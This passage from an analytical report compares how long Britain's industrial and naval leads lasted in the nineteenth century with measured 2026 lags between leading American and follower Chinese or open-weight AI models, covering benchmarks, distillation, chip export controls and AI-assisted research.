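Most of the fleet still consisted of wooden sailing ships, and most of the soldiers carried flintlock muskets, which European armies had used since about 1700. Near the village of Sanyuanli, rain stopped the muskets from firing, and villagers armed mostly with hoes and spears surrounded a detachment of Indian soldiers until reinforcements rescued it. Industrial technology let Britain win faster and further inland, but Britain would probably have won at sea without it.

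The fall of Chinkiang let the British block the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. China made peace in August 1842 (USC US-China Institute, *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*).

| Subject | What China agreed to |
|---|---|
| Trade | Open five ports, set regular customs duties and end the monopoly of licensed Chinese merchants |
| Territory | Cede Hong Kong for ever |
| Money | Pay 21 million dollars by the end of 1845: 6 million for the opium, 3 million for merchants' debts and 12 million for the war |
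| Guarantee | Let Britain hold two islands until it had paid and opened the ports |
| Diplomacy | Deal with British officials as equals |

The terms were harsh, but they left the emperor in charge of China. They did not even legalize opium. Legalizing it took a second war, from 1856 to 1860, in which France fought on Britain's side.

### India and the limits of superior weapons

Britain conquered much of India before it had an industrial lead. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000. He had secretly arranged for a large part of the enemy army to stand aside. The battle took place several years before James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny. By 1818 the Company ruled or dominated most of the subcontinent, and it did not use a steamship in war until it fought Burma in 1824.

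The East India Company relied on disciplined infantry and on Indian allies, soldiers and taxes. Once it controlled Bengal's revenue, it could pay for an army to conquer the next state. This was a kind of compounding lead, but it came from taxation rather than technology.

CCCOnline's *3.20 Technology* says technology explains how European dominance grew from 35 per cent of the globe to over 80 per cent during the nineteenth century. Steamships, better guns and quinine, a drug against malaria, helped Europeans conquer Africa, but technology from the Industrial Revolution can't explain the first 35 per cent. According to a review in Connections of a book by Daniel Headrick, when European expansion began in the fifteenth century, Western technology was little different from that of rival civilizations and in some respects worse.

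Better weapons didn't guarantee victory either, especially where Britain's ships couldn't go. In January 1842, a few months before China made peace, about 4,500 British and Indian soldiers and 12,000 civilians retreated from Kabul through the Afghan mountains. Afghan fighters, cold and hunger killed most of them.

### Against Russia, the United States and Germany

In 1860 Britain's industrial output per person was eight times Russia's. Yet when Britain went to war with Russia in 1854, mainly to protect the Ottoman Empire, it needed the French army. France sent about 310,000 soldiers over the course of the Crimean War and Britain fewer than 100,000. The allies took eleven months to capture the naval base at Sevastopol. About 21,000 British soldiers died, some 16,000 of them from disease. The peace treaty of 1856 banned Russian warships from the Black Sea. Russia renounced the ban in 1870,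 while France was fighting Prussia, and Britain accepted this the next year.

The American Civil War of 1861 to 1865 showed the strength and limits of British power. In November 1861 a Union warship stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys. Britain demanded their release, sent about 11,000 soldiers to Canada and stopped selling the Union saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder that came mostly from British India. The Union released the men within weeks. But by the end of the war the Union had about a million soldiers, and Britain had little hope of defending Canada against them. In 1872, thirty years after collecting an indemnity itself, Britain paid the United States 15.5 million dollars for damage done by Confederate ships from British yards.

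Britain had even less influence over German unification. In 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to fight other countries too. Prussia and Austria attacked the next year, and Britain stayed out because France would not join in. Prussia then defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. In 1870 the German states mobilized more than a million men, while Britain could have sent a few tens of thousands.

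The next table compares Bairoch's estimates of total industrial output in 1880 with approximate figures for armed forces. Output is scaled so that Britain in 1900 equals 100.

| | Industrial output | Soldiers and sailors | Military spending | Warship tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 73 | 370,000 | £25 million | 650,000 |
| France | 25 | 540,000 | £31 million | 270,000 |
| Germany | 27 | 430,000 | £20 million | 90,000 |
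| Russia | 25 | 790,000 | £30 million | 200,000 |
| United States | 47 | 34,000 | £11 million | 170,000 |

Britain had nearly three times the industrial output of any other European country but fewer men under arms than France, Germany or Russia. It spent less on its military than France or Russia did, and much of that money went into a fleet bigger than the French, German and Russian fleets together. The fleet could blockade Germany or France but couldn't occupy either.

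### How long a naval lead lasted

Kokotajlo takes much of his evidence for the 30-year claim from warships. Warships became obsolete quickly, but this also let a rival start again with the newest type. For two famous leads, the table shows how long the rival took to launch a comparable ship and to complete it or put it into service.

| First ship | Reply | Lead at launch | Lead in service |
|---|---|---|---|
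| *Gloire* (France, 1859) | HMS *Warrior* (Britain, 1860) | 13 months | 14 months |
| HMS *Dreadnought* (Britain, 1906) | *Nassau* (Germany, 1908) | 25 months | 34 months |

France's *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad, was a wooden steamship covered in iron plates 12 centimetres thick. France built one first partly because Britain was reluctant to. Britain had the most wooden warships, so a new type of ship would make more British ships obsolete than French ones. In 1858 Baldwin Walker, who was in charge of ship design for the Royal Navy, advised against major changes until a foreign power forced Britain to make them. He was confident that British industry would then let the navy catch up.

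Six months before France launched the ironclad *Gloire*, Britain ordered the *Warrior* in response. The *Warrior* had an iron hull, was more than 50% heavier than the *Gloire* and was slightly faster. French ironworks struggled to supply enough iron for such hulls, so most of France's next ironclads had wooden hulls under their armour. Britain's industrial lead therefore did more to help it respond quickly than to help it have the idea first.

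Britain chose to move first with *Dreadnought*. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Japan had begun a similar ship, the *Satsuma*, several months before Britain began *Dreadnought*, and the American Congress had already approved two.

Germany began the *Nassau* about 22 months after Britain began *Dreadnought*, and took 26 months to build it, compared with 14 for the British ship. The *Nassau* therefore entered service about 34 months after *Dreadnought*, and Britain's faster shipbuilding accounted for about 12 of those months. By then Britain had seven ships of the new kind, counting three battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour. Germany's new ships also couldn't use the Kiel Canal, which linked the country's two coasts, until Germany finished widening it in 1914.

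Britain had the only modern battleships in Europe for nearly three years. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed for *Dreadnought*, suggested more than once that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour without warning. King Edward VII is said to have told him he must be mad. Even a successful attack would have left the German army untouched. *Dreadnought* also made Britain's own older battleships obsolete, so Germany had less to catch up with. Germany's warship tonnage rose from about a quarter of Britain's in 1900 to nearly half in 1914.

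No industrial power was ever 30 years ahead of its main rivals in weapons generally, so none of this refutes Kokotajlo's premise. The leads at sea lasted one to three years. If everything had happened 10 to 100 times as fast, *Dreadnought*'s lead would have lasted between ten days and three and a half months.

The longest lead between major European powers was probably in rifles. Prussia adopted the needle gun, a breech-loading rifle, in 1841. Austria was still using slower muzzle-loaders when the two went to war 25 years later. At Königgrätz, the decisive battle, Prussia lost about 9,000 men and Austria about 44,000, half of them taken prisoner. The rifle was only part of the reason, since Prussia had also moved and organized its army better. In 1870 France had a better rifle than Prussia, with about twice the range, but lost to the Germans, who had better artillery and got more men to the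 front sooner.

A 30-year lead across all weapons would be a greater advantage than a 25-year lead in rifles. But Kokotajlo's naval examples are about sinking ships, and conquering the world would also require occupying it. Britain probably had a technical lead of more than 30 years over China, and used it to obtain ports and money. It is plausible that a 30-year lead would be enough to win battles, but much less certain that the winner could rule afterward.

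### Could Britain have dominated its peers?

Britain never dominated the other industrial powers, and one of the two main explanations is that it couldn't. Its army was small, and the countries it would have had to defeat could have joined forces. In 1880 France, Germany and Russia together had slightly more industrial output than Britain and almost five times as many men under arms. Britain was concerned about facing several enemies at once, so from 1889 it aimed to keep a navy as strong as the next two combined.

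Kokotajlo's scale helps show how much a coalition matters. He guesses that in 1941 the Axis powers were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would give their opponents roughly an 85 per cent chance of winning. The Axis had conquered most of Europe by then, which Britain never came close to doing.

Yet no great coalition formed against Britain in the nineteenth century. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson argue that states tend to unite against a dominant army on the Continent but not against a dominant sea power, because a navy threatens their independence less. Britain would probably have faced a coalition if it had built an army large enough to conquer its neighbours. Germany's rise did provoke one. By 1914 Germany had what Stapleton, in *The Unpredictable Dynamo*, calls "the finest armed forces in Europe", and Britain, France and Russia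 had settled their quarrels and drawn together against it.

The other explanation is that Britain didn't try to turn its wealth into military power. In 1880 it spent only about 2 per cent of its national income on its armed forces. If it had spent 10 per cent, its military budget would have been about £120 million, more than those of France, Germany, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Italy combined. Those countries could have raised their spending too, but Britain clearly had room to do more, as it showed in the First World War when it built an army of nearly 4 million men.

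Britain also opened its markets when its lead was near its height. It repealed the Corn Laws in 1846 and the Navigation Acts, which had protected British shipping, in 1849. Macmillan attributes the repeal of the Corn Laws to famine in Ireland and to the growing number of people in industrial towns who needed cheap food. Most of Britain's rivals were also its customers, and impoverishing them would have brought little benefit. One calculation for 1913 suggests that Britain would have gained very little income even if the rest of the world had had no industry.

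The two explanations overlap, because industrializing made conquest both harder and less attractive. By 1913 Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat, much of it from countries it didn't control, including the United States and Russia. Its empire was also expensive to protect. Kennedy uses the term *imperial overstretch* for when a state has more commitments than it can defend at once, and his examples include Britain around 1900.

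Inability better explains why Britain did not dominate the other industrial powers as a group. In the First World War it built a mass army and fought alongside France, Russia and later the United States, yet it still took four years to defeat Germany and its allies. In the rest of the world, choice explains more. Britain could probably have taken more of China's coast than Hong Kong in 1842, but it wanted customers and did not want to pay to govern them.

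The United States in 1945 is a better test of whether a country with the means would use them. It made more than half of the world's manufactured goods at the end of the Second World War, according to the passages of Kennedy's book that kwharbaugh reproduces. That was more than twice Britain's peak share on Bairoch's figures. Kennedy calls the American position "artificially high", because the country's rivals were in ruins. Until 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It used its strength to build alliances and military bases around the world, but did not try to conquer the Soviet Union and could not force it out of eastern Europe. The American share of world manufacturing fell to 45 per cent by 1953 and 31.5 per cent by 1980.

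## How long leads in AI last and what holds followers back

Davidson expects followers to copy AI at least as fast as leaders invent it, while Kokotajlo expects copying to fall behind. Neither can test this on systems that don't exist yet. But several groups now measure how far behind today's followers are, and most estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months. On that evidence, AI is spreading much faster than British machinery did, although the followers are not clearly getting closer.

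### How to measure a lag between models

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People can use a *closed* model only through its developer. The gap between open-weight and closed models isn't quite the same as the gap between Chinese and American models. Alibaba, a Chinese company, keeps some of its largest models closed, and OpenAI, an American company, has released an open-weight one. Writers often treat the two gaps as one because the best open-weight models have mostly come from Chinese companies and the best closed ones from American companies.

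The usual method resembles the one used earlier for Belgium and Britain. In yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag of an open-weight model is

$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

where *D* is its release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI, compares models on an index that combines many tests into one score. On that index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models since January 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. For Chinese models, open or closed, Epoch gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

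An 8-point gap seems larger than a four-month one. Epoch compares 8 points with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year between February 2025 and April 2026, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes more than six months.

### Five lags for one model

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how much the measured lead depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking skills, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed it more broadly.

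| Test | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding tests | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index of general ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

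Z.ai had an interest in a good result, and CAISI accepted only that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. The two cyber results come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The short tasks were 70 separate problems, such as finding a weakness in a program. One of the long attacks has 32 steps in a simulated company network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

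AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The gap in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found through most of 2025. But GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jumps.

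Followers were also cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost about $15 a task and GLM-5.2 about $6, so a customer who doesn't need the newest abilities may prefer the follower's model.

### Why public scores may flatter followers

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one ranking of front-end coding. Two government institutes then tested its hacking, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it "significantly below" the most recent leading models. Both results can be right, because a model that is excellent at building web pages can still be mediocre at breaking into browsers.

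Developers can also train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. It describes the published scores of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, as genuine, but says the model is probably good at a narrower range of things than its American rivals. Private tests are harder to train for. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run a private test called WeirdML, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

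If that applied to Epoch's four-month figure, the true gap would be nearly eight months. CAISI found an eight-month gap for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The match may be a coincidence, but four months looks more like the low end of the range than the middle.

Percentages are an even less reliable measure of the lead than months. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). The 3 per cent came from scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench test. The gap sounds bigger if you count the points lost, since the Chinese model lost about 14 per cent more than the American one if the maximum is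 100. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 47 and 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, a gap of 28 per cent. The American companies had released new models in between, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests.

### Leads between companies and between countries

The next table applies the same method to individual companies, using Epoch's scores up to May 2026. The lags are this reference's own calculations.

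| Company | Best model | Score | First model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | Itself | None |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | Itself | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 9 weeks |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |
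| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8 months |

Alibaba and Z.ai scored within a quarter of a point of each other, but their lags differ by three months. This is because GPT-5's score of 150.0 falls between theirs, and nobody released a better model for more than three months after GPT-5. Each score is also uncertain by several points, so a single company's lag means little.

The American companies were much closer to one another than to the Chinese ones, and being first has evidently not helped a company stay there. From August 2025 to May 2026, OpenAI and Google took first place from each other four times, and Google's two periods in the lead lasted 23 and 14 days. In a broader 2026 count, Epoch found 17 changes of leader and a median time in first place of seven weeks.

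Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, although no company has stayed there long. The race between countries is a closer parallel to Britain and its neighbours than the race between companies, because a country keeps its lead when one of its companies overtakes another. The companies' short stays at the top are therefore good evidence against one company gaining a lasting lead, but little evidence about whether a country could.

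### What a lag in public models leaves out

All these figures start from release dates. A developer can use a model for its own research months before selling it, or never release it. Epoch's table, for example, lists a Google DeepMind system for mathematicians as unreleased and gives it no score.

The real lag between two AI companies is longer than the public one whenever the leader keeps its models private for longer than the follower does. Suppose an American company uses a model privately for three months before release, and its Chinese rival releases a similar one four months after the American release, having used it privately for one month. The public lag is four months, but the American company had the ability six months before its rival.

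Followers sometimes delay releasing their models too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. A developer that sells access to a closed model can monitor customers and ban some of them, but it can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded. If more developers delay releases for this reason, the gap between the open and closed models available to the public could widen even if the gap in what developers can build stays the same.

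Governments care about the length of the lag because it gives them time to prepare. AISI describes it as the period in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. On that view, an eight-month lead would let them slow down by twice as much as a four-month lead.

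### How followers learn

AI knowledge spreads in some of the same ways that Britain's industrial knowledge did. Companies publish research and release open-weight models that anyone can download, and researchers change jobs. The chief executive of Moonshot and the chief AI scientist of Tencent, both Chinese companies, returned from the United States. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), cites a study in which 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for experiments.

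Qian concludes that staff moves are too slow to matter much during a short slowdown. That may be so, but the share of researchers who stay is a poor measure of how much knowledge leaves. Nearly all of Britain's cotton workers also stayed at home, but the departure of one, Samuel Slater, was enough to start an American cotton industry.

The newest route is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design. Anthropic competes with these developers, which is a reason for some caution about its figure. But according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic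 загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and also concluded that Chinese models learn from American ones.

Distillation may not pass on all of the leading model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general scores would imply. Distillation teaches a follower only what is in the answers it collects, and the leader decides which questions its model will answer.

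Distillation also depends on the leader continuing to sell access to its models. Companies can make it harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. People familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai told Reuters that such measures had slowed both companies (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, November 2026). One of them said Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta instead. As in nineteenth-century Britain, a single seller can't close off the technology if others will still supply it.

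Someone who stole a model's parameters would have the model itself, so theft could eliminate a lag overnight. Outsiders know less about theft than about other ways of catching up, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it.

### Chips, electricity and data

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues that this won't decide the AI race, because factories use most of that electricity and China is short of the chips and memory needed to use it for computing. Cheap electricity makes it easier to run less efficient chips. But Tom's Hardware lists a forthcoming Huawei chip at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

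Qian doubts that China has an advantage in data either. Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so American and Chinese companies mostly start by training on the same Western internet. Developers now do more of the work afterwards, when they train a model on specialized tasks. One estimate puts this later training at 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 and 55 per cent by late 2026. Chinese companies still buy some of the specialized data for this training.

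Chips are also what the American government has tried hardest to control. Shipping Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, to China has required an American licence since 2022. But Chinese companies could rent H100s in other countries. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, relays a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the three routes the rule covers.

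| How Chinese companies got computing power | What the American government now requires |
|---|---|
| Renting it from data centres abroad | A licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that provides them with more than a set amount |
| Diverting chips through other countries | A licence for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies |
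| Designing chips and having foreign factories make them | Tighter limits on what those factories can make without a licence |

The limit in the first row is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 15,832 units, so 758 H100s exceed the limit.

That is not much computing for a leading developer. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 758 of them would need about seven months for the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch estimates went into Kimi K2.5, and seven years for its rough estimate for GPT-5. Epoch did not make this calculation, which leaves out the extra chips needed for experiments and serving customers.

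The rule limits what each data centre or linked group of data centres can provide, so a company might get around the limit by renting from several unconnected ones. The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because they haven't been exported. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence, and officials will judge applications case by case.

Even so, export controls on chips should be easier to enforce than Britain's ban on exporting machinery. Chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are, and a data centre's refusal to tell them counts as a warning sign. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas British customs officers had to watch every port for parts from hundreds of workshops. Smuggling also achieves less, because very few factories could copy an advanced chip. A smuggled machine could serve as a pattern for a whole industry, but a smuggled chip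 mostly gives its owner the use of that one chip.

### Are the controls working?

The Reuters sources said that Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, and that the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

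Longer intervals between releases increase a company's average lag, but tests on release day would miss this. Suppose that each new model is 5 months behind when it comes out. The company offers that model until its next release, so with six months between releases its lag grows from 5 months to 11 and averages 8. With twelve months between releases, it grows to 17 and averages 11. China's national lag would grow less than this, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

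Tom's Hardware expects Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind, from an estimated three to six in September. It made that forecast a week after the rule took effect, and anonymous sources at companies that want the rule relaxed may exaggerate its effects. Earlier controls clearly did not stop Chinese companies from staying within about seven months on average. Those controls may still have kept the gap from shrinking to a few weeks, as it is between American companies, but without a comparison case nobody can say how much of the gap they explain.

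### Does AI yet speed up its own development?

In both Davidson's work and the RAND model, the leader's advantage is biggest when AI improves AI. The strongest figures come from AI developers. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude, supervised by people, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for those ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. According to Help Net Security, over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in.

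An outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), was less encouraging. It gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that writing code is now easier to automate than judging which results are sound.

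The share of the work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably speeds up some of the rest too, but the part it leads still takes some time and needs supervision.

To lengthen its lead, a developer also has to speed up more than its followers do. Suppose the two start level and share nothing, and AI makes the leader 1.3 times as fast and the follower 1.2 times as fast. After a year, the follower would be where the leader was about one month earlier. If the speedups were 25 and 10 times, the figures *AI 2027* gives for August 2027, the gap would be about seven months.

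Progress on Epoch's index hasn't accelerated either. The best score rose at about 18 points a year between February and August 2025, and at about 16 a year from then until September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The gaps between American companies had stayed at a few weeks up to May. So far, then, these figures don't show that the leader's AI is helping it pull further ahead. AI may already be speeding up research without affecting the figures, because the problems get harder or because every leading company benefits.

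### Industrial Britain's lead and today's, in doublings

Four months is far shorter than Belgium's 28 years, but AI also improves much faster than British industry did. One way to allow for that is to count how many times the leader's level has doubled since it was equal to the follower's. In 1860 Britain's industrial output per person was 2.29 times Belgium's, which is 1.2 doublings.

The research organization METR measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This *task horizon* is doubling about every four months, according to recent estimates. The table combines that rate with the lags above, using this report's own calculations.

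| Leader and follower | Lead | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Belgium, 1860 | 2.29 to 1 | 1.2 |
| Britain and France, 1860 | 3.20 to 1 | 1.7 |
| Britain and Germany, 1860 | 4.27 to 1 | 2.1 |
| Closed and open-weight models, 2026 (Epoch) | 4 months | 1.0 |
| American and Chinese models, average since 2023 (Epoch) | 7 months | 1.8 |
| American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 (CAISI) | 8 months | 2.0 |

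By this measure the American lead over China is about as large as Britain's lead over France or Germany in 1860, and much larger than a lag of a few months sounds. The lead also grows if progress speeds up and the lag doesn't shrink. METR's figures for 2019 to 2025 show the horizon doubling about every seven months, so a four-month lag then equalled only 0.6 of a doubling.

The resemblance is only loose, because doubling means something different in each case. When Britain's index doubled, each person on average produced twice as much. When a task horizon doubles, the model can finish jobs twice as long, which may be worth far more than twice as much to a customer, or hardly any more. The lags in the table also come from other tests, so lags measured on METR's tests might be longer or shorter. METR's January 2026 table put the doubling time at about three months, which would make every AI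 figure in the last column about a third larger.

Lags between AI models are also measured from one developer's release to another's, whereas Britain's lead on Bairoch's index depended on how widely new technology was used. In France, coke smelting of iron became widespread only decades after its first use. A country could likewise be four months behind in its best model but years behind in using AI, or behind in models but ahead in using them.
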